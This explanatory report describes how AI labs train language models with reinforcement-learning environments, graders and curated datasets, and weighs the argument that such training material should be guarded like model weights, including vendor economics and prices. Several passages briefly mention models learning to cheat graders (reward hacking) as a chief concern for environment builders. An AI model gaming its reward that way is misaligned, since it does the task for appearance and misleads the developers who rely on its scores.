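# Reinforcement-learning environments, reward models and proprietary training data as capability assets

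## How reinforcement learning turns graded tasks into ability

AI developers use reinforcement-learning environments, reward models and purpose-made datasets to train language models to carry out tasks, such as repairing software or filling in a spreadsheet. These materials are separate from the finished model. For example, a lab may own a simulated office, a set of assignments and a program that marks the results, none of which is a usable chatbot or agent. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, many of them at companies that sell environments. They report that developers first used reinforcement learning in this way on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, starting with OpenAI's o1, and have since moved into office work. Some people now argue that labs should guard this material as closely as the models. How useful it would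 be to anyone else depends on how the training works.

### Base models, post-training and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a piece of text, giving a probability for every possible token. Training changes the weights, not the code. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with its training data and code, has 758 gigabytes of weights.

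Most of a model's training consists of predicting existing text. The trainer (the software that runs the process) feeds in a passage, checks the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this way. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, points out that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another quiz question instead of an answer, because that is what usually came next in its training text.

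Post-training is all the training after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting text, but on worked examples, and then moves on to reinforcement learning. The order can vary. K2-Horizon's developers gave their largest model 4.7 days of reinforcement learning and then 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning. The point where post-training starts has also become less clear. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers of leading coding models now add a "midtraining" stage before post-training, in which the model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work.

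Reinforcement learning can train a model on a problem without a written solution, as long as there is some way to tell whether an attempt solved it. Any attempt that passes the check counts as a success. Text prediction, by contrast, needs a correct text, because the model learns to copy each token in it.

### One training step

Suppose an open-source calendar library has a function that adds a month to a date, and the function crashes on 31 January because there is no 31 February. A user reports the bug, and a volunteer fixes it and adds tests to make sure it stays fixed.

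*SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark for coding models, set the pattern for turning such an episode into a task. Its creators looked for accepted code changes that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. They then restored the project to its state before each change and kept the change only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it. About 90,000 code changes from 12 projects yielded 2,294 tasks. Developers who train on tasks of this sort usually also run "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, to catch fixes that break other parts of the code.

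In the calendar example, the environment is the rewound copy of the library, plus the operating system and the tools the model can use on it, such as a command line and an editor. The task is the bug report, which serves as the instruction, plus the means of grading the result. The grader is the program that runs the tests. A coding environment often holds just one task, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A single training run can use many environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model across 147. Barber and Denain note, however, that some people use "environment" to mean a single task in its container.

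A training step starts when the trainer draws the calendar task and launches several copies of the environment, each isolated in its own sandbox. The same model works in every copy. It writes a command, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command based on that output. One attempt might list the files, open the faulty function, reproduce the crash, edit three lines and submit. Another might edit the wrong file. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an early difference in wording can lead to a different repair.

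A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, commands and results. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) train a bug-fixing agent in a similar way and represent each trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions that begins with the bug report. The model chooses each action based only on the history so far. It cannot see the machine's state directly and learns about it only from what its commands return.

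When an attempt ends, the grader runs the tests on the library as the model left it. Under the strictest common rule, which *SWE-Master* (2026) follows, the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The procedure looks similar outside coding. Mercor, a company that sells training data, describes sandboxes in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) that each contain a simulated firm's documents, email and chat. Once the model has finished, a checking program runs inside the sandbox, and the trainer receives the score with the trajectory. Mercor ran 16 attempts per task, while K2-Horizon's developers ran between 8 and 128, depending on the kind of work.

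Each score is slow to obtain. For coding tasks, the trainer must start a sandbox and run a test suite after an episode of tens to hundreds of tool calls (*Rufus-Air*, 2026). Scores can also be wrong because the infrastructure fails. If a sandbox crashes halfway through a good repair, a score of 0 would teach the model to avoid that repair. K2-Horizon's developers therefore discard all attempts at a task if the infrastructure failed during any of them.

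### From scores to changed weights

The trainer now has a set of scores and must turn them into a change in the weights. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here A is the attempt's advantage, r is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the scores in the group.

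Say the model makes eight attempts at the calendar bug and two of them pass. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8], or about 0.433. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero before rounding.

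The trainer assigns that one number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. It skips tokens that came from the environment, such as test output, because the model did not generate them. For each token the model wrote, the trainer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the token's probability. It then adjusts the weights to make the token more likely in that situation if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

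This method reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones. If the model ran twenty commands in the wrong part of the code before it found the faulty function, those commands become more likely, as does the edit that fixed the bug. The method still works because the trainer repeats it over many tasks and attempts, and habits that appear as often in failures as in successes gain nothing on balance. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used 16 tasks per round, with eight attempts at each, and covered 1,700 tasks once in 108 rounds. They work for Surge AI, which sells tasks of this kind.

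The advantages depend heavily on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A success gets the largest push when it is the only one in its group of attempts, but the group's combined update depends on all the attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass-or-fail scores, this combined update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores. Other things being equal, the model therefore learns most from a task when it passes half its attempts.

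### When every attempt gets the same score

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the weights do not change even though the trainer has run eight sandboxes and generated eight long trajectories. The standard deviation is also zero, so Golubev and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Often, all the attempts in a group pass or all fail. If each attempt passes with probability p (the pass rate), this happens in a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, Mehta and colleagues put that at 43% when the pass rate is 10%, and at 66% when it is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal because every attempt would get the same result.

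Developers have several ways around the problem. The method in *DAPO* (2025) samples more tasks than it needs, discards groups in which the attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Before their training run began, Rufus-Air's developers removed tasks that their model always or never solved. Larger groups also help, but they require more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts to deliver 95% of the signal that an unlimited number would give, while a problem it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

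Another remedy is to change the grader. Mehta and colleagues score each attempt by the fraction of requested checks it passes, so passing 3 of 12 scores 0.25, but an attempt that breaks anything that worked before scores zero. Eight failed repairs can then receive different scores, and the trainer can favour the one that came closest.

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. A small model may fail to fix the calendar bug every time while a large one fixes it easily, so tasks that suit one lab's model could be useless to anyone else who obtains them.

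A group of attempts with no successes gives the trainer nothing to favour, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Consistent with this, DeepSeekMath found that training improved the answer the model gave most often across repeated tries, but did not raise the share of problems for which at least one try was right. The more recent figures in *K2-Horizon* are more mixed. During training on office work, the success rate of single attempts rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, but some tasks went from never solved to sometimes solved. These figures come from the training tasks themselves, so they do not show how far the gains extend to other tasks.

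### Training on the successful attempts

A developer can also use the same tasks and graders to produce training examples. It runs a model on the tasks, keeps the trajectories that passed, and trains a model to predict them token by token, as it would with any other text. In the calendar example, the developer would keep the two successful repairs as worked examples and discard the six failures.

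Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They selected 7,249 bug-fixing tasks from a public collection and ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that had already had some post-training, ten times on each. The 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests became the fine-tuning dataset. One round of training on it raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, from 11% to 20%. The model had mainly struggled to format commands correctly, and the successful examples helped correct this. Reinforcement learning on tasks from the same pool then raised the score to 39%.

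A model can learn from trajectories that a different model produced. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a stronger model attempts the tasks and a smaller "student" model trains on the successful attempts. K2-Horizon's developers generated much of their fine-tuning data with open models from two other companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. They first trained K2-Horizon on all the trajectories, then once more on only the correct ones.

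Supervised fine-tuning is easier to run than reinforcement learning. It can use a single good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in score. For that reason, some of Barber and Denain's interviewees favoured fine-tuning where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. However, it discards the information in failed attempts. *DeepSeekMath* compared the approaches on a small mathematics model. Fine-tuning on correct answers collected once, at the start, did worst. Collecting new correct answers as the model improved did better, and GRPO, which also pushes the model away from its wrong answers, did best.

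### Four kinds of training material

"Training material" means what a developer needs for both methods besides the model, the training software and the computers. An environment is the software setting in which the model acts, like the rewound calendar library with its command line and editor. A grader scores an attempt and may be a program that runs tests, a model that judges the work against a written rubric, or a reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score answers. A curated dataset is a set of examples selected for training, such as the 6,548 successful trajectories. A data-generation pipeline is the code, models and filters that produce new tasks or examples, such as a system that finds bug fixes in public repositories and turns each into a task with tests.

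## The argument that training material is now the thing to guard

Proposals for securing AI labs have usually concentrated on the weights. The argument for guarding training material at least as closely has four premises:

1. Most gains in AI capability now come from reinforcement learning and from data made for the purpose.
2. The scarce input to this kind of training is the training material.
3. Whoever obtains the training material gains the capability.
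4. Labs and governments protect training material less well than they protect weights.

Therefore, a lab that concentrates on guarding its weights leaves its main asset exposed. This conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if a stolen task suite were useless to whoever took it, poor protection would hardly matter.

### From secret methods to training data

The idea that a lab's secrets matter as much as its weights predates the current market for environments. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, said labs must protect both their weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind more capable systems. It treated the secrets as the more urgent problem. Aschenbrenner argued that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without knowledge of how it was made, but that labs were already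 developing the methods for the next generation, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He argued that those methods could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster ten times larger, or more. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, Chinese spies routinely take algorithmic secrets from a leading American company and eventually steal its weights.

Aschenbrenner worried mainly about ideas, and thought a short conversation could give away many of the important ones. Leaking a collection of several thousand coding tasks, by contrast, requires copying the files.

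*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is really better data. Forecasters often use the term for whatever AI progress is not explained by more computing power. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger datasets that fit the tasks people care about. He includes in this data replicas of popular websites for reinforcement learning and recordings of people using them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because it covers better data too.

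Millidge said that the claim rested on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did something close to this with public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They trained only small models and tested them on fairly easy questions. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. The results support Millidge on the value of data, but the experiment covered only base-model training, not environments, and anyone could download the datasets that produced the gains.

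### Dagher's case that data is a strategic asset

The most developed policy version of the argument is Dagher (2026), *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published on the website Lawfare in September 2026. Dagher compares training data with computer chips. AI models need both, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but virtually no law governs what American data vendors sell to Chinese AI labs. Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale who has held fellowships at two policy institutes, wants the government to bar such sales.

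The argument begins with a change in training data. Early models learned from text that anyone could collect from the internet, but agents need environments, and someone has to build the software, tasks and graders. For one set of simulated firms, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who spent five to ten days on the work.

Dagher then argues that the ability to build such things accumulates in a few companies. A lab trains on a batch of tasks, finds out what its model still cannot do, and orders more. The vendor learns more about what works with each round. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard, which would make an experienced vendor difficult to replace. Labs also pay several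 times more for environments that the vendor promises not to sell to anyone else, which suggests they expect an advantage from data their rivals lack.

On this account, China cannot easily make its own training material. Dagher cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Even if Chinese companies could reproduce the data, they would have to devote scarce computing power to it, because vendors now use frontier models to generate material and judge attempts. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on model use than on staff. China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad.

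All this shows that good training material is expensive and that buyers value it. Dagher offers much less evidence that it improves the buyer's model. The main support is the research firm SemiAnalysis's belief, stated without measurements, that environments from the vendor Surge helped two Chinese labs a great deal. Dagher is also concerned with lawful sales, so "unprotected" here means that the law permits the trade, not that a lab's files are easy to steal.

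The closest support for the argument about theft comes from RAND, an American research institute. A later RAND report extends its earlier framework for securing weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A lab can keep weights in one place and guard them there, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Training material is stored in files, like weights, but outside vendors and contractors often make it, so copies may exist in places the lab does not control.

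### Who else makes the argument, and what they gain from it

The SemiAnalysis statement comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026). They argue that reinforcement learning now drives the major gains and that its tasks, unlike internet text, mostly have to be made from scratch. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its research, and the article presents recent events as confirming a prediction the firm made in June 2025.

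Vendors have a more direct interest. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, spoke at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which published the talk as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Foody told an audience of companies building AI products that data often sets a company apart more than computing power or researchers do, and he recommended datasets that Mercor makes for a single customer's exclusive use. The host put Mercor's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, double what it had been roughly four months earlier. Mercor gains if people believe that training material is valuable and scarce, but it would lose customers if governments acted on Dagher's conclusion.

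The same two sources also contain evidence against scarcity. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. They think Anthropic deliberately buys from many of them to make environments a cheap commodity, and they note that Prime Intellect gives its environments away. Four companies can dominate sales without being the only ones able to do the work. Foody said Mercor also sells ready-made datasets to several customers at once, because it makes no sense for ten labs to build the same thing.

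Foody also conceded that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger model creates, although he said people must write most tasks at the frontier because a model cannot reliably identify its own mistakes. A lab that is some way behind can therefore generate part of what the leaders had to pay experts for, which affects who would benefit from stolen material. The concession goes against Mercor's commercial interest, so it is more credible than the claims about competitive advantage.

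Labs behave as if their data purchases are sensitive. When Meta took over much of the data vendor Scale AI in 2025, several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from seeing the data they most wanted, according to Kourabi and Patel. This suggests that even knowing what a rival orders is useful.

### Base-model training against reinforcement learning

Whether most gains now come from reinforcement learning is partly a question of measurement. If a lab improves its product without improving the base model, the gain must come from post-training or from the way the lab runs the model. Labs track base models by their pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.90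 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

The best-known case for reinforcement learning is OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Figures from Anthropic support part of this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on an index of overall ability that Anthropic calculates. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for OpenAI's models:

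| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

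"Much of" is about right, because reasoning models also do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the group's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

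Progress did not speed up on one of Epoch AI's four measures. That measure uses WeirdML, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. If so, progress sped up only where labs had suitable tasks to train on, which would fit the view that the tasks matter. It would also mean that a task suite improves a model mainly at the kinds of work it covers.

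The labs also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both jumps, since Anthropic may have adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's jump to AI help with its research.

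The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to the argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase that the models had not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

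Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same graph that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. He also concludes that the base models improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onward.

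The graph warrants caution. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, suspects its shape is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact unlikely. The turn may also reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up base-model training. On this reading, it fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then ran several larger training runs with computing power it already had. Such growth need not continue at the same rate, though Pachocki thinks another wave of advances in base-model training could arrive as soon as 2027.

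The catch-up explanation also weakens the argument based on OpenAI's 18 months on one base model. If OpenAI relied on post-training because its base-model training had gone wrong, its experience shows how far post-training can go, but not that base models had stopped mattering. Kourabi and Patel make the same point, calling OpenAI an "existence proof" and adding that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger base-model training over the same period. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats the slowdown more broadly, as the end of an era of scaling up base models, but the 2026 figures have made that view out of date.

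The first premise therefore fits OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 but is too strong for 2026. A weaker version still holds, namely that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a fixed base model and that labs still rely on it heavily. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic says it has thousands of environments. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push labs to put still more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If this forecast is right, training material could be extremely valuable even without further progress in base models.

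The contrast is also less clear for two other reasons. First, labs use purpose-made data in earlier stages of training too. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save trajectories from environments and reuse them in midtraining. Some of the recent improvement in base models could therefore come from training material, but the loss figures don't measure how much. Second, a model learns little from tasks it always fails, so the same set of difficult tasks can be worth more to a lab with a strong base model than to a lab with a weak one.

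### Five tests for a capability asset

A capability asset is something whose possession makes its holder able to build or run a more capable model. Whether something qualifies, and whether it is worth guarding, depends on five tests:

- Causal contribution: would the holder's model be less capable without it?
- Scarcity: is it hard to get an equivalent elsewhere at reasonable cost?
- Portability: does it still work for a new holder, with different models, computers and staff?
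- Durability: does it keep its value as models improve?
- Excludability: can the owner stop others from using it?

A file of weights rates very highly on causal contribution because it is the trained model. It is also highly portable, since a new holder needs only suitable hardware and a harness. Its scarcity depends on how far the lab is ahead. A model slightly better than Kimi K3, whose weights are public, gives a thief only a slight advantage. Durability is its main weakness, because a better model may appear within months and the file doesn't show how to build one. The holder can still train the stolen model further or use it to produce examples for another model. The owner can exclude others by locking the file down, but it must also be on the machines that answer customers' requests, and Aschenbrenner argued that these need the same protection as the training cluster.

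Customer logs, the records of what people ask a model to do and how it responds, are harder to classify. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected user data lets Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding software, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Such logs are scarce because no other company has the same customers. But to train on them, someone would have to rebuild the original setting and write a grader, or select good examples for fine-tuning. A record of someone fixing a bug may lack the rest of the code, so a new holder could not rerun the episode, and it may not show whether the fix worked. Google knows how hundreds of millions of people use its office software but, in Kourabi and Patel's view, had not yet fully used this in training. Logs also age as software and users' habits change, so a continuing supply is worth more than a single copy. The company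 can restrict access to its logs, though each customer may keep a copy of their own conversations. Logs are best seen as raw material that becomes a capability asset only for someone with a pipeline to process it.

An experienced engineer's know-how can contribute as much as any file. It includes knowing which tasks a model learns from, which graders it will learn to cheat, and why a training run has stalled. This know-how is scarce. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. Engineers can take their know-how to a new employer, but that employer must supply computing power and a decent base model. Particular tricks go out of date or become public, but the ability to find new ones lasts longer. Know-how differs most from weights in its excludability, because a lab can stop a departing engineer from copying files but not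 from remembering what worked. Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect such secrets, because they could closely vet and monitor a few dozen people. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though someone could give it away in an hour's conversation.

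## Environments and task suites

Environments are the easiest place to test the claim that training material is scarce, because labs buy many of them from outside companies and people in the industry have disclosed the prices. Whether those prices are high depends on what goes into an environment.

### Copies of websites, office software and whole companies

The simplest environments are copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire overseas developers to reproduce sites such as DoorDash or Uber Eats, then sell the copies to labs. Barber and Denain give the example of an Airbnb clone with realistic listings, prices and filters, in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom in a city for certain dates. The model receives a structured description of each page and responds by clicking or typing. A program checks its final answer.

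Labs need copies of websites because training requires many identical instances that can be reset after each attempt, which is not possible with a live booking site. Site owners also resist automated access. Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Google has tightened its limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail, which also makes those products harder to copy.

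Replicas of office software, such as Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, take more work to build than one of a shopping site because they have more functions. Developers can also combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor in one environment. A simulated colleague can then message the model halfway through a job to ask for an extra feature, as often happens to human programmers.

Some builders run real software instead of imitating it. *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software firm that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes and extends, uses four existing products that anyone can host: GitLab for code, Plane for project management, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for documents. Its creators filled them with data and had language models play the other employees. The startup HUD sells tools for the same approach. The tools wrap a program in a container, add a layer that turns the model's instruction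 to click a point on the screen into a real click, and return the result.

The most elaborate environments simulate a whole business. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Surge AI built around a fictional online retailer of computer parts. The model works in customer support, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products, warranties and the like. To decide on a refund, it may have to look up the order, the return window, the condition of the product and the company's policy. The builders included the kinds of flaws found in real business data, such as conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that stop at ten results without a warning. The startup Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms out of large codebases, system logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M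 to train reliable AI agents*).

### One expert-built world, part by part

Mercor has published 33 simulated projects in banking, consulting and law, which it calls worlds. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) describes how the company made them. The worlds serve as a benchmark, but they have the same parts as a training environment. In one world, a fictional consultancy called NorthPoint Strategy Partners is helping PureLife Wellness plan a five-year expansion into foreign markets.

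| Part | What a typical world contains | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nine applications with 63 tools, including mail, chat, calendar and spreadsheets | Mercor's developers, once for all the worlds |
| Files | About 166 emails, reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and other documents | Professionals who act out the project |
| Task prompts | 14 or 15 assignments | The professionals |
| Success criteria | About four true-or-false statements per task, plus a correct answer | The professionals; a language model applies them |

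Making the files is the most unusual step. Mercor assigned professionals to teams, with roles such as partner or analyst and one person as the customer. They then did the project much as they would have done a real one, exchanging emails, doing research and revising their spreadsheets and slides. The material they produced along the way became the world's files.

The professionals wrote the tasks for each world only after it was complete. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share in a particular set of annual accounts. To calculate this one number, the model has to find both documents and take the right figure from each. While writing, the experts could try a task on leading models of the time and make it harder if the models solved it too easily. They also wrote a correct answer to each task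 and marked it against their own criteria to make sure the criteria matched the task.

Mercor can reuse the software in every world, but each new world needs another team of professionals for a week or two, and then more of their time for the tasks.

### What separates a good suite from a bad one

Barber and Denain asked 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing, what makes an environment good. The interviewees worked at environment startups, leading labs and newer, smaller labs. Their most consistent answer, in January 2026, was resistance to reward hacking, which depends largely on the grader. The other qualities they named concern the tasks.

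A task must be possible. If a model never passes, the task may be very hard, or a file may be missing. One founder would accept a pass rate of zero only if a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer. Mercor ran this kind of check on 96 tasks, a fifth of its benchmark, and found a minor fault in the prompt, criteria or labels of 10% of them. Even experienced professionals can leave out necessary files. In *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), two experts, each with more than ten years in the pharmaceutical industry, chose the files for eight tasks. After they had merged their drafts of the tasks, two of the 16 sets of files lacked evidence that the final version required.

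Difficulty also has to suit the model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance, so a lab that can run large groups can use harder tasks. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with starting pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to solve the 0% tasks after learning from the others.

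The same interviewee said that a lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The task still produces a signal at that point, and the update is about twice as large as at a pass rate of 5%. Labs probably drop it because they would rather spend the computing power on something the model cannot yet do than on making it slightly more reliable.

Interviewees wanted the tasks in a suite to draw on shared skills, so that practice on one helps with others. In CoreCraft, for example, GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's orders in November. Its search returned ten results, the most the tool returns at once, and it treated them as the complete list. Learning to request the next page would help in almost any job that involves a database. Mehta and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks in a single pass. Its pass rate on 150 other CoreCraft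 tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use and customer service rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points.

The team attributes these gains outside the environment to its quality, diversity and realism. That may be right, but the team did not train the same model on a worse environment for comparison, and Surge AI uses such qualities to market the environments it sells. The experiment shows that training on 1,000 good tasks can improve a model beyond the setting they came from, but not which features of the tasks were responsible.

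Realism is hard to define, and builders disagree about how to achieve it. In CoreCraft, every record exists to support some task. Hua and Lian think that building an environment around its tasks removes an important part of real work. To measure the effect, they reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one and gave three models the same eight tasks twice, once with only the files an expert had picked out, typically nine, and once with the hundreds of files that the employee doing the task could see. The models met 76.7% of the success criteria with the experts' selection and 68.0% with the full set.

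The whole difference came from searching, since models that found the relevant documents did about as well in either condition. A suite in which experts have already picked out the files would therefore give a model little practice at finding things. Hua and Lian used only eight tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6 points), and they tested models without training any. They also found that swapping one expert's selection of files for the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, so two suites with identical prompts and criteria can differ noticeably in difficulty because different people assembled the files.

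### Prices and budgets

Most of the known prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a website copy is Kourabi and Patel's figure.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000; rarely, $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
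| A vendor's contract with a lab | From about $300,000 to more than $1 million a quarter |

At these rates, a suite of 1,000 tasks, the number that Mehta and colleagues used for training, would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, or perhaps $10 million for exclusive rights to the most expensive kind. Training on the tasks may cost more than buying them. Mechanize, which sells coding environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task. Mechanize benefits from this estimate because it gives labs a reason to pay more for good tasks, but training on bad tasks does waste money for anyone who pays for the computing.

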